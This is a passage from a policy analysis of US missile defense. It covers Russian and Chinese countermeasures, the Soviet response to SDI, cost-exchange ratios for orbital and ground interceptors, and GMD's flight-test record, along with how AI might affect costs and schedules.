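A glide vehicle launches on a ballistic missile, separates at the end of the boost phase, and glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. GMD's kill vehicles can't follow it there. Ground radars also detect it late, because a glider at an altitude of 50 km doesn't rise above a radar's horizon until it is about 800 km away. At 6 km per second, it covers that distance in a little over two minutes.

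Russia's glide vehicle, Avangard, has been on combat duty since December 2019, according to National Security Journal's *Russia’s Mach 20 Avangard Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*. Its main limit is weight. Pimpale writes that Sarmat, Russia's new heavy ICBM, can carry 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangards, so switching to gliders would reduce that missile's warheads by four fifths. Gliders are also as vulnerable to boost-phase weapons as any other payload. The US is developing tracking satellites and a ship-launched interceptor to attack them later in flight. Pimpale thinks these could handle the three to five gliders that one surviving submarine might carry, but admits gliders could fly around the defended areas and hit targets elsewhere.

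Weapons sent through orbit can arrive from an unexpected direction. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that Sarmat should be able to fly part of an orbit and approach the United States over the South Pole, which existing American defenses do not cover. Pimpale notes that such weapons need a stronger rocket and a lighter warhead because they must carry extra fuel to come back down. He adds that they are too big for submarines and mobile launchers. The southern route from Siberia is about 30,000 km long and takes over an hour, compared with about half an hour over the Arctic. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch, so the attacker would avoid the northern defenses but lose the element of surprise.

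Sarmat is only just entering service. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026) describes satellite images from June 2026 that suggest a crew had loaded one section of a missile into a silo near Uzhur in Siberia. Sarmat flew successfully in April 2022 and May 2026. Between those flights, one exploded in its silo and another reportedly crashed just after launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said the missile could begin combat duty by the end of 2026.

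Ordinary cruise missiles and bombers are much older and are in service. They never enter space, so neither orbiting interceptors nor GMD can hit them. A ground-level radar can't detect a cruise missile flying at 50 meters until it is about 25 km away, which is 100 seconds of flight at 900 km per hour. The missile is easy to shoot down once detected, but the US is a large area to cover with such short-range detection. Machine learning could help by picking out low-flying missiles in noisy data from many cheap sensors. Bombers usually have to carry cruise missiles fairly close to their targets before launching them, and few airfields would survive a first strike.

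Range does not limit Burevestnik, a Russian cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. In theory, it could circle for days and approach from any side. President Putin declared a test successful in October 2025. The Insider reported in *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) that both of the aircraft Russia uses to track such tests were on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, which suggests that Russia was preparing another. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses a probable deployment site about 300 miles north of Moscow, next to a nuclear storage facility.

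Burevestnik's test record is poor. Al Jundi's *Nuclear Propulsion and Strategic Balance* reports that the US had counted 13 tests by early 2019, 11 of which failed. An explosion in August 2019 killed five people. At the speed of an ordinary cruise missile, Burevestnik would take about nine hours to cover 8,000 km, and it may leave a radioactive trail, according to Nilsen's *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* (2026). The US tested a similar engine on the ground in the early 1960s and dropped the project in 1964. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that Russia can strike the United States without it. That holds against today's defenses, but Burevestnik would matter more if the US could stop most ballistic missiles.

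Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant to strike coastal cities. According to Liang and Karamitsu, Putin announced in late October 2025 that a submarine had launched one for the first time and that the torpedo's reactor had started and driven it for a while. Outsiders have verified little of what Russia says about Poseidon. Pimpale regards it as the least credible of these threats, because it can attack only the coast and because defenders could place sonar near the main cities and use normal torpedoes against it. Using torpedoes against it may be harder than Pimpale suggests. Russia claims Poseidon can travel at 100 knots, much faster than normal torpedoes, so they would have to meet it head-on. Even at that speed, Poseidon would take about a day and a half to travel 7,000 km.

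Poseidon and Burevestnik are too slow for a surprise attack, but speed matters little in a second strike, because the prospect of retaliation a day later would deter a leader from attacking Russia almost as much as a faster response. These weapons are therefore a bigger problem for Pimpale's standard, a defense that absorbs a weakened second strike, than their speed suggests. Pimpale answers that a first strike would destroy most of the submarines that launch Poseidon, and that better ways of finding missile submarines would find Poseidon too. Burevestnik is harder to dismiss, because Russia could launch it from deep inside its own territory.

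### How other countries responded to earlier defenses

The best-documented case is the Soviet response to SDI, which Podvig describes using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defense industry. In July 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large programs of missile defenses and space weapons. Most of the projects in them predated SDI, although the programs looked like a Soviet version of it. For example, Skif, the laser program behind the lost spacecraft, dated from 1976. The defense industry had used SDI to argue for funding projects it already wanted to build.

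The cheaper Soviet response came later and had a clearer cause. In October 1986, two days after a summit in Reykjavik where missile defense was a central dispute, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures to an American defense, especially its space-based part. The resulting plans included shorter boost phases, spinning missiles, heat-absorbing coatings, gliding warheads and weapons to attack satellites. Designers also studied giving the largest Soviet ICBM eight small second stages, so that it would split into eight targets while the motors were still burning. Most of these projects were relatively inexpensive and used proven technology.

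The Soviet Union never deployed the countermeasures designed to get missiles past the defense. Podvig explains that they were contingency plans, in case arms control failed or the US left the ABM Treaty, but they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their arsenal while SDI was still running. Podvig's account casts doubt on Pimpale's statement that the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its warhead stockpile in the 1980s in response to American missile defense. Podvig's documents show that the Soviet Union began modernizing its missiles around 1983, before SDI formally existed, and planned to add countermeasures to the next generation.

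Some of these plans outlived the Soviet Union. Avangard grew out of Albatros, a glide vehicle that Soviet designers proposed in 1987 to get through SDI. Chatham House reports that Russia revived the work after the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The vehicle's purpose appears in documents from the time, which is fairly strong evidence that American missile defense led to its development.

The evidence that missile defense prompted Burevestnik and Poseidon is weaker. When Putin unveiled them in March 2018, he cited the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as the reason for them. He had also warned in 2001 that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons other than ballistic missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The warning came long before the weapons, so it can't be an excuse invented for them, but it doesn't show that missile defense was the main reason for building them. The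 Atlantic Council considers other possible motives, including a domestic jobs program. Russia would probably have built something like Sarmat anyway, to replace old liquid-fueled ICBMs that it has kept more than 20 years past their planned lives.

There is no Chinese equivalent of Kataev's papers. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) cites China's objections in 2016 to an American missile defense battery in South Korea and its joint statements with Russia in 2019 and 2022. The Pentagon provides better evidence. It disputes China's complaints but reported in 2022 that Chinese leaders feared an American breakthrough that would make their ballistic missiles ineffective. Russia and China have also developed and tested glide vehicles, anti-satellite weapons and a system that sends warheads through orbit. All three would help against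 American defenses, though anti-satellite weapons and shorter-range gliders would also be useful in a conventional war over Taiwan.

The United States responded to Soviet defenses in much the same way. In the 1960s, the Pentagon planned against a "greater than expected" Soviet defense, one better than even the high-end intelligence estimates. In 1968, its head of research told the Senate that the US had acquired missiles with multiple warheads to stay ahead of whatever the Soviet Union might do. Sankaran cites two former Pentagon officials who wrote that American forces could by then kill half the Soviet population, when the Pentagon had judged a fifth to be enough for deterrence.

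American reassurances are unlikely to prevent such planning. US officials once ridiculed Russian worries that SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor for shorter-range missiles, could be used against ICBMs, but in November 2020 a newer version destroyed an ICBM-range target in a test. AI-accelerated research would make reassurance even harder, because a rival can count silos and satellites but can't easily see how good a new design or a software update is. The rival would probably plan for the worst and begin its countermeasures early, perhaps before the US had decided to build anything.

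### Weapons that never leave the ground

Interceptors can't stop a desperate country from detonating a hidden nuclear stockpile where it is stored, a threat that Goldstein and Salib describe. The threat rests on the assumption that enough explosions would cause a nuclear winter, which would also ruin the attacker.

Exploding a nuclear stockpile in a desert or under a mountain might not cool the climate much, because very little would burn. Most studies of nuclear winter assume that soot from burning cities fills the upper atmosphere.

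Pimpale discusses a version that relies on fallout. A state could surround its bombs with cobalt, which the explosion would turn into a radioactive form with a half-life of about five years. About a quarter would remain after ten years, so people could not simply wait in shelters for it to decay. Wind would carry some of the fallout to the enemy. But China and the United States are far apart, and most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the country that set off the bombs would suffer much more. Pimpale guesses that the threatened country might lose tens of thousands to millions of people, depending on the number of bombs and how well it had prepared.

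A threat that would poison the population of the country making it is hard to believe in most disputes. No government would carry it out over a trade concession or a disputed island, though it might if it expected to be annihilated anyway. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that the US could not credibly make nuclear threats against Russia over Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a nuclear reply. So a threat to poison one's own population could plausibly deter an attempt to destroy the country, but it would do little against a stronger power that used its missile defense to extract one limited concession after another.

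A government could make the threat more believable by automating it. Goldstein and Salib describe "dead hand" systems that would launch a country's weapons unless someone regularly sent a coded signal. The same arrangement could set off a buried stockpile. It would remove the doubt about whether a leader would give the order, but a lost signal or a software fault could kill millions of people in peacetime.

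The threat deters only if the enemy knows about the weapons, but Pimpale expects them to sit at fixed sites, where a first strike could destroy them before they went off. A state could announce the stockpile and hide its location, but the enemy might then suspect a bluff. AI could help the stronger side search for the site with better sensors and analysis of satellite images, and prepare its food supply and shelters for fallout. Pimpale considers such bombs relatively easy to design, so the weaker side would need little help from AI.

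## Checking the cost against the cost of more warheads

McNamara rejected a full-scale Nike-X because the Soviet Union could add warheads for less than the US would spend to stop them. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made that objection the basis of a condition for deploying any defense developed under SDI. The defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that the US could add defenses for less than the Soviet Union would pay to overcome them. Otherwise, Nitze argued, the Soviet Union would have good reason to build more missiles. Congress wrote the conditions on survival and cost into law later that year.

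Truthdig's *Dome of Delusion* argues that SDI never met the cost condition, because an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors with cheaper warheads or fool them with decoys.

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost to offset one added warhead or missile divided by the attacker's cost to add it. A defense meets Nitze's condition if the ratio is below one. At a ratio of 20, an attacker who spends $1 billion on new missiles forces the defender to spend $20 billion to stay as safe as before.

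### Total cost and the cost of one more missile

The ratio of defense cost to warhead cost depends only on the defense costs that grow with the attack, though the public argument about Golden Dome is mostly about its total cost. CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years includes $90 billion for tracking satellites and $92 billion for general research and testing, according to New Space Economy. Neither cost would grow much if North Korea built one more missile.

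TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the space-based interceptors account for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion total and could engage ten ICBMs at once. If an eleventh missile required a tenth more satellites, defending against it would cost the US about $74 billion over 20 years. Without the space-based interceptors, the system would cost $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported, but it would have no boost-phase layer.

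General Guetlein has said that CBO's assumed price per satellite would miss his program's targets, and that he expects AI and new manufacturing methods to help industry do better (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*). He may be right, but the Pentagon hasn't published those targets. Its own figure of $185 billion over ten years doesn't show the cost of stopping one more missile either, because the Pentagon hasn't published how many interceptors that would cover or how many missiles they could stop.

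### What the attacker pays

Russia and China don't publish the prices of their ICBMs. The American price is a poor guide because it includes rebuilding silos and command centers. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel, the next American ICBM, would cost $141 billion, or about $214 million for each of some 660 missiles. A country with a working production line could probably add a missile for much less. The calculations below use $50 million for an ICBM with its launcher and warhead, which is a guess, and $200 million as a high figure.

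Loading a stored warhead onto an existing missile is far cheaper, because the attacker already owns both. In its 2020 report *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces If the New START Treaty Expires*, the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the US could modestly increase its deployed warheads this way at little cost. An assumed price of $1 million per warhead is therefore probably too high for Russia, which has many in storage. China has fewer to spare and would have to make new ones.

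A balloon decoy is mostly a kilogram of coated plastic, so $100,000 seems a generous estimate of the cost of making one. Designing and testing the first would cost more.

An attacker facing a boost-phase defense could also launch decoy boosters, cheap rockets without nuclear warheads. Wright warns that the defense might not be able to tell them from real missiles before it had to fire. Rocket Lab's Electron, a small commercial rocket, gives a rough idea of the price. Each launch cost the company $5.7 million in 2024, according to Pimpale.

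| What the attacker adds | Assumed cost | Which defense has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM, high figure | $200 million | Any |
| ICBM, low figure | $50 million | Any |
| Decoy booster | $6 million | Boost-phase |
| Stored warhead on an existing missile | $1 million | Midcourse and terminal |
| Balloon decoy | $100,000 | Midcourse |

The cheapest ways to enlarge an attack, adding warheads or decoys to each missile, don't work against a boost-phase defense, because one hit stops the missile with everything it carries. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes a limited Russian or Chinese strike in which a dozen missiles carry 60 warheads. A boost-phase defense would face 12 targets instead of 60 warheads and their decoys, and doubling the warheads on each missile wouldn't add any targets.

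### The price of an interceptor in orbit

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors might cost about $20 billion, and calls this well within a superpower's budget. Half of the money is for launching the satellites, which weigh about 1,000 kg each, on reusable rockets such as Starship at $100 per kg. The other half is for the satellites themselves, at $100,000 each.

The $100,000 figure has a weak starting point, because it is based on a forecast of what Brilliant Pebbles would cost, and nobody ever built them in quantity. In 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that several thousand would cost $1.6 billion to produce. Pimpale converts this to between $0.88 million and $1.47 million per interceptor in today's money, then reduces it to between $50,000 and $200,000 to allow for mass production and AI.

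More recent estimates are much higher. Booz Allen's presenters said in 2025 that satellites resembling Brilliant Swarms cost about $10 million each, and Wright uses that figure. CBO assumes an average of $22 million. Pimpale's price is 1/100 of Booz Allen's and less than 1/200 of CBO's. At that price, a complete interceptor would cost about as much as one star tracker can cost today.

Pimpale forecasts that military hardware in general will become ten times cheaper. If AI reduced satellite costs by that much, Booz Allen's $10 million satellites would still cost $1 million each. Reducing that to $100,000 would require cutting 99% of the present cost, including most of the cost of optics, propellant and assembly.

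The $20 billion also buys only one set of satellites. Thin air at their altitude slows them, and they eventually run out of the propellant that keeps them up. Booz Allen expects its satellites to last four or five years, and CBO assumes five. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) therefore calls launching a constellation merely a down payment. Four sets over 20 years would raise Pimpale's total to $80 billion, or $4 billion a year. The US could easily afford that if the satellites cost so little.

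*Build Your Own Golden Dome* (2025), by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, provides a framework for comparing the costs of different versions of Golden Dome, based on what each is meant to do. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, says an expansive version could cost $3.6 trillion over 20 years, and a robust layer of space-based interceptors alone could exceed $6 trillion. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, attributes both figures to Harrison's institute and reports that the $6 trillion would pay for as many as 85,400 interceptors.

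These estimates are easier to compare as the cost of keeping one interceptor in orbit for 20 years, including replacements.

| Basis of the estimate | One interceptor for 20 years | 2,000 interceptors for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 satellite, $100 per kg to launch | $0.8 million | $1.6 billion |
| Booz Allen's $10 million satellite | $43 million to $53 million | $85 billion to $105 billion |
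| 85,400 interceptors for $6 trillion | $70 million | $140 billion |
| 7,800 interceptors for $743 billion | $95 million | $190 billion |

The last three estimates agree to within about a factor of two, even though they cover constellations of very different sizes. They could still all be wrong, because they extrapolate from satellites that companies build today. But someone who thinks an interceptor will cost a hundredth as much should be able to explain which parts become cheaper, and why.

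### Cheaper launch

Supporters often point to cheaper launch as the reason to try again. The Atlantic Council lists it first among the advances that have made a comprehensive defense "far more feasible," ahead of manufacturing, sensors and AI. According to Breaking Defense (2025), two older studies that CBO reviewed in 2025 had assumed launch prices of $9,800 to $10,600 per pound, but the average had since fallen to about $1,200.

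*Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that the older studies put the 20-year cost at $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors and $831 billion for 2,000. Current launch prices reduce those figures to $161 billion and $542 billion. Launch fell from about 40% of the cost to less than 10%, so further cuts in launch prices would save little. In CBO's newer estimate, which assumes a launch price of $500 per kg, launch accounts for less than 5%.

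Launch would matter again if the satellites became very cheap. In Pimpale's estimate it is half of the cost, even at $100 per kg.

### One more missile from the same place

In Wright's better arrangement, if an attacker adds one missile to an existing base, the defender must add one satellite at each of 2,000 points. The table gives the cost of launching these satellites once. The heavier satellites give commanders 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, while the lighter ones allow no time for a decision.

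| Launch price | 2,000 satellites of 2,490 kg | 2,000 satellites of 855 kg |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 per kg (older studies) | $110 billion | $38 billion |
| $2,650 per kg (2025 average) | $13 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $500 per kg | $2.5 billion | $855 million |
| $100 per kg | $498 million | $171 million |

Even if launch cost only $100 per kg and the satellites were free, the defender would spend more than three times the price of a $50 million ICBM to launch the lighter satellites, and ten times its price to launch the heavier ones.

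Over 20 years, the defender has to buy and launch about four sets of satellites, while the attacker's missile can stay in its silo the whole time. The next table assumes the lighter satellites and a launch price of $100 per kg. It leaves out the cost of operating the satellites and the missile.

| Price of each satellite | Defender's cost for one added missile | Ratio if the ICBM costs $50 million | Ratio if it costs $200 million |
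|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $81 billion | 1,600 | 400 |
| $1 million | $8.7 billion | 170 | 43 |
| $100,000 | $1.5 billion | 30 | 7 |
| Nothing | $680 million | 14 | 3 |

For the ratio to reach one against a $50 million ICBM, each satellite could cost only $6,250, including launch. At $100 per kg, launching a 63 kg satellite would spend all of that and leave nothing for building it. Against a $200 million ICBM, the limit would be $25,000.

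Cheaper launch alone could not close the gap. Even if the 855 kg satellites were free, launch would have to cost about $7 per kg to break even against the cheaper ICBM, or $29 against the more expensive one. The fuel and liquid oxygen for one Starship flight probably cost around $1 million, which is already $10 per kg if the rocket carries 100 tons.

Lighter satellites would help more. With the very optimistic kill vehicle described earlier, a satellite that fired with no time allowed for a decision would weigh about 330 kg. At $100,000 each, the ratio would be 21 for the cheaper ICBM and about five for the more expensive one.

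A defender that needed its constellation for only five years could skip the replacements. Its ratios would then be a quarter of those in the table, or about seven and two for $100,000 satellites. That might suit a government planning a first strike, the case Pimpale considers, but not one that wants lasting protection.

Pimpale assumes a less favorable constellation that needs 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten from the same place. At $200,000 per interceptor including launch, each added missile would cost the defender $2 billion before replacements. CBO's constellation is more favorable, with 780 satellites per missile and two shots at each missile. If those satellites cost $100,000 and weighed 855 kg each, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's over 20 years would be about 12 for the cheaper ICBM and three for the expensive one.

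The attacker's burn time can affect these ratios as much as a change in prices. Lair and colleagues call it a key factor in the size of a constellation, and therefore in its cost. The American Physical Society's lowest estimate for countering one liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 was 400 interceptors. With satellites of the same weight and price, that would lower the ratio to 1.5 for a $200 million missile. An orbital defense could therefore come closest to matching the cost of an old, slow-burning and expensive missile.

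Decoy boosters would make the ratio much worse. If one cost $6 million and the defense had to treat it as a real missile, the ratio would be about 250, even with $100,000 satellites. The lighter satellites make this trick easier because they have to fire 45 seconds after launch, when the defense has seen very little of the missile's flight, so a rocket that imitated only those 45 seconds might be enough. Giving commanders 30 more seconds would force the attacker to build a better imitation, but would require the heavier satellites.

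An attacker could also shoot satellites down. If the defender added one interceptor at every point, the attacker would need only two more hits to open a hole. At $10 million per shot, the attacker would spend $20 million to undo an addition that cost the defender at least $371 million to buy and launch. This is one reason Nitze asked both whether a defense could survive and what it cost.

### Missiles from many places

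The same 2,000 satellites also add one interceptor above each of the other launch sites. If an attacker built 30 missiles at 30 sites far enough apart, the defender could counter all of them with one addition to the constellation. The defender's cost per missile would be a thirtieth of what it would be if all 30 were at one site.

In Wright's arrangement, about 30 of the 2,000 satellites would be above China at any moment, and about 90 above Russia, which is larger and lies farther north, where the orbits are closer together. If China spread new missiles evenly over its territory, each new missile would therefore cost the defender about $50 million over 20 years with $100,000 satellites. The ratio of the defender's cost to the missile's cost would be about one for the cheaper ICBM, or about a third if the missiles were spread evenly over Russia. With $10 million satellites, the ratios would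 still be 54 for China and 18 for Russia.

So the cost ratio against China is favorable only if satellites are very cheap and China scatters its missiles. China has no reason to scatter them if it expects a space-based defense. It could concentrate new silos in one region, and a submarine already launches all its missiles from one place. North Korea is so small that all launches there count as coming from the same place.

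The distance between launchers would help the defender more after a first strike. Mobile launchers carry one missile each, and those that survive might be hundreds of kilometers apart and unable to coordinate. For this reason, Pimpale considers them less of a threat to an orbital defense than a submarine. But Pimpale notes that a country expecting such a defense might keep its submarines close together to fire a larger salvo, even though this would make them easier to find.

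### Interceptors on the ground

Ground-based interceptors don't need replacing every five years, and most of them can be close enough to engage the same attack. The three sites in CBO's system, with 60 long-range interceptors each, would together cost $46 billion over 20 years, or about $256 million per interceptor, including its share of the site. Adding an interceptor to an existing site should cost much less.

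Midcourse interceptors have to counter whatever the attacker can add most cheaply. The next table assumes that the defender fires four shots at each object. The first row uses the 2011 price of $70 million for a GMD interceptor plus $21 million for its silo, and the second uses Pimpale's forecast of a $3 million interceptor with the same silo cost. In the third, each interceptor carries 20 small kill vehicles, so four shots use a fifth of an interceptor. The last row also assumes that interceptors share launch sites, which lowers the silo cost to $2 million per interceptor.

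| Interceptor | Cost of four shots | Ratio for a stored warhead | Ratio for a convincing balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMD at 2011 prices | $364 million | 364 | 3,640 |
| $3 million interceptor | $96 million | 96 | 960 |
| The same with 20 kill vehicles | $4.8 million | 5 | 48 |
| The same with shared launch sites | $1 million | 1 | 10 |

At 2011 prices, Russia could load 500 stored warheads for $500 million, and the US would have to spend $182 billion in response, almost as much as the Pentagon's estimate for all of Golden Dome. Under the most favorable assumptions in the table, the US response would also cost $500 million. Most of that reduction comes from putting many kill vehicles on one rocket and many rockets at one site.

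The last two rows are based on the generous assumption that 20 kill vehicles and their booster together cost no more than Pimpale's interceptor with only one. They also depend on discrimination, because a balloon that the defense can't rule out uses up as many kill vehicles as a warhead but costs the attacker a tenth as much. Firing again only after a miss would cut the average number of shots from four to fewer than two, but the cost ratio for balloons would still be above four.

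Defending missile silos gives the defender a better ratio. In the earlier example of preferential defense, an attacker fired two warheads at each of 400 silos and the defender saved about 64. If the attacker adds 400 warheads, one more for each silo, the defender can save as many silos as before with about 350 more interceptors.

If those 400 warheads required 100 new missiles at $50 million each, the attacker would spend $5 billion. Short-range interceptors at $10 million each would cost the defender $3.5 billion, so the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's would be 0.7. If the attacker loaded stored warheads instead, it would spend only $400 million, and the ratio would be almost nine. To match the attacker's spending, the defender would then need interceptors that cost a little over $1 million each. A tenfold saving from AI would bring them below that price, so silo defense could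 meet Nitze's condition with far smaller savings than an orbital defense would need.

### If the attacker's costs fall too

All these ratios are based on the assumption that AI lowers the defender's costs without changing the attacker's. In *The Future of Missile Defense* (The National Interest, 2024), Korb and Cimbala expect AI and other new technologies to greatly improve both defense and offense.

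If AI reduced the price of a satellite from $10 million to $1 million and left the attacker's costs unchanged, the ratio for the cheaper ICBM would fall from 1,600 to 170. If AI also reduced the price of that ICBM from $50 million to $20 million, the ratio would be about 430. The defender would still gain, but less than half as much as a forecast that held the attacker's costs fixed would predict.

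Some of the attacker's costs are already so low that they can hardly fall. Loading a stored warhead, for example, takes little engineering. Better AI would do more for a country that has to develop decoys or fast-burning motors from scratch, and these technologies could make the defense less effective without adding warheads. In that case, the ratio should include the attacker's development cost, divided among all the missiles that use the new technology. A $1 billion program for 500 missiles adds only $2 million to each.

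### Whether a rich defender can accept a poor ratio

A defender much richer than the attacker can afford a ratio above one. If North Korea, for example, added 40 ICBMs at $50 million each, it would spend $2 billion, a lot for a country whose whole military budget is probably a few billion dollars a year. With CBO's constellation and $100,000 satellites, the US would spend about $23 billion over 20 years to keep up. The ratio would be about 12, but the US would be spending only about $1.2 billion a year out of a defense budget of over $800 billion.

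At CBO's prices, the same response would cost about $3 trillion, or $150 billion a year. Countering 40 missiles from one of the world's poorest countries would therefore take almost a fifth of the defense budget. Even against North Korea, the argument from wealth depends on interceptors becoming much cheaper.

The argument that the US can outspend its adversary is much weaker against China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the US spends about three times as much on its military as China does. If both countries spent the same share of their military budgets on this competition, the US could spend about $3 for every $1 China spent. A hundred more Chinese ICBMs at one base might cost $5 billion. Countering them from orbit would cost about $150 billion over 20 years if each satellite cost $100,000, and $8 trillion if each cost $10 million.

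A warhead that hits a city would destroy far more than even a very expensive interceptor costs, so a defender might also argue that the price of an ICBM is the wrong comparison. This is a good reason to buy a defense if the attack stays the same size. But if the attacker adds enough missiles to get the same number of warheads through, the defender pays for the defense and loses the city anyway.

Attackers don't always respond, and money isn't their only constraint. North Korea was once short of mobile launchers, and China may not be able to make warheads as fast as it would like. Such limits could let a defender stay ahead for a while, even at a ratio well above one. CBO warns that a defense could prompt countries like North Korea to build more missiles or better countermeasures. It also notes that Russia and China could overwhelm its notional system with the forces they already have, so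 they wouldn't have to spend anything to defeat it.

Guetlein seems to think there is a limit to what the country should spend on missile defense. "We cannot protect this nation and bankrupt it at the same time," he said, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome*.

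## Checking how long testing and deployment would take

Even if AI made interceptors cheap enough, the US would need years to test and build a defense, and other countries could use those years to prepare against it. Engineers first choose a design and test its parts on the ground, then fly prototypes against targets. Next, factories start production, and crews dig silos or launch satellites. Finally, the new weapons have to work with the radars, satellites and command network. Programs often overlap these steps to save time, but skipping one is risky.

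### How much time faster design would save

Amdahl's law limits time savings in the same way as cost savings. Suppose a program takes 12 years and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half shrinks from six years to about seven months, but the other half still takes six years, so the program takes 6.6 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the program would still take six years.

The Next Generation Interceptor, the successor to GMD's present interceptors, is a useful example. The Pentagon awarded the first contracts in March 2021. Collins (2026), director of the Missile Defense Agency, gave Congress the rest of the schedule in April 2026.

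| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First contracts | March 2021 |
| Review of the complete design | Late 2026 |
| Flight of two kill vehicles | 2028 |
| Start of low-rate production | 2028 |
| Two flights of the complete interceptor | 2029 |
| First delivery | 2030 |

The first interceptor will take about nine years, and nearly six of those come before the design review. If AI made everything before the review ten times faster, the first interceptor would arrive after just under four years. But those six years also include work on real hardware, especially the solid-propellant motors, which Collins says have delayed the program more than anything else. If hardware work took up half of the six years and AI didn't speed it up, the first interceptor would still take about six and a half years.

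Steps that involve little new design can be slow too. In December 2023, the agency tested a GMD interceptor that burns only two of its three stages, and it put that option into service about two years later. For the system the US is building to defend Guam from missiles, the environmental review alone took two and a half years. AI could speed up the writing and analysis in such a review, but could not shorten the time the public gets to comment.

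Integration depends on agencies as well as engineers. General Guetlein told senators in April that Golden Dome's greatest challenge is organizational, not technical (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). If he is right, faster research would help less than Amdahl's law suggests.

In another respect, the law may be too pessimistic because it treats the slow part of a program as fixed. Missile programs lose a lot of that time to failures and redesigns, some of which better design might avoid.

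### Building thousands of satellites

An orbital defense needs a minimum rate of production because its satellites wear out. If they last five years, a factory that builds 3,000 a year can sustain at most 15,000 in orbit. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink internet satellites in 2025. At that pace, the US could launch CBO's 7,800 interceptors in less than three years, but it could never reach the 100,000 in Pimpale's estimate.

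Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years and agrees that production and launches, not design, would determine how long it takes. Building 100,000 satellites in that time would require making 20,000 to 33,000 a year. Starship would have to launch every one to two days, carrying 100 tons per flight. The American Physical Society's forecast of a decade or more seems safer for a first constellation, though it doesn't account for AI.

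The space-based interceptor has passed only the first of its four milestones. For the last two, the competing companies must show that their interceptors work in space and then as part of Golden Dome, according to Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026). Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman say they are on track for demonstrations in orbit by the end of 2027.

### The flight-test record of GMD

GMD and its prototypes hit the target in 12 of 20 intercept tests between October 1999 and December 2023, leaving out a 2007 test in which the target itself failed. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) counts 13 intercepts, probably because two interceptors each hit an object in a 2019 test. The eight failures had these causes:

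| Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | The kill vehicle's infrared sensor lost its cooling |
| July 2000 | The kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |
| December 2002 | The kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |
| December 2004 | The interceptor did not leave its silo |
| February 2005 | The interceptor did not leave its silo |
| January 2010 | The radar and a thruster on the kill vehicle malfunctioned |
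| December 2010 | Vibration disturbed the kill vehicle's guidance |
| July 2013 | The kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |

Five of the eight failures occurred before the kill vehicle could look for a target. These were ordinary faults of engineering and workmanship, and AI could plausibly help engineers catch more of them. The vibration fault was harder because it appeared only in space and engineers could not fully reproduce it on the ground. The agency needed three and a half years to fix it and hit a target with the corrected kill vehicle.

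The tests were also easier than a real attack. Each had a single target missile, and the testers knew roughly when it would fly. In the early tests, the target released one to three balloons that looked quite different from the warhead. The targets in the successful 2006 and 2007 tests carried no decoys, and in 2008 the decoys failed to deploy. Some later targets carried countermeasures, but the agency has kept the details secret. Only two tests, in 2017 and 2019, used a target with the range of an ICBM.

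In the latest test, the interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile that a C-17 cargo plane had released over the Pacific, according to Roaten (2023). The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* quotes the agency as saying that a sea-based radar identified the target with "enhanced discrimination software." The result is encouraging but means little without knowing what other objects the radar had to distinguish the target from. Northrop Grumman called the test the program's final planned flight test.

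Twelve hits in 20 tests is a success rate of 60%, close to Pimpale's 55%. But so few tests leave a wide range of possible kill probabilities, from about 36% to 81% at 95% confidence. With four independent shots at each warhead, the chance of stopping ten single-warhead missiles without decoys could therefore be from 16% to 99%.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* gives a better combined figure of 59 hits in 74 attempts since 2001 for GMD, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis system. Most of those hits came from THAAD and Aegis, which were built mainly for shorter-range missiles.

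To show with 95% confidence that an interceptor hits at least 80% of the time, the US would need 14 hits in a row. GMD's tests came about 15 months apart on average, so 14 more would take over 17 years. Collins wants Golden Dome to have test opportunities at least every quarter. If each were used for an intercept test, 14 would take three and a half years. AI could help make that pace affordable by making interceptors and targets cheaper, which may be one of the most valuable things it could do for missile defense.

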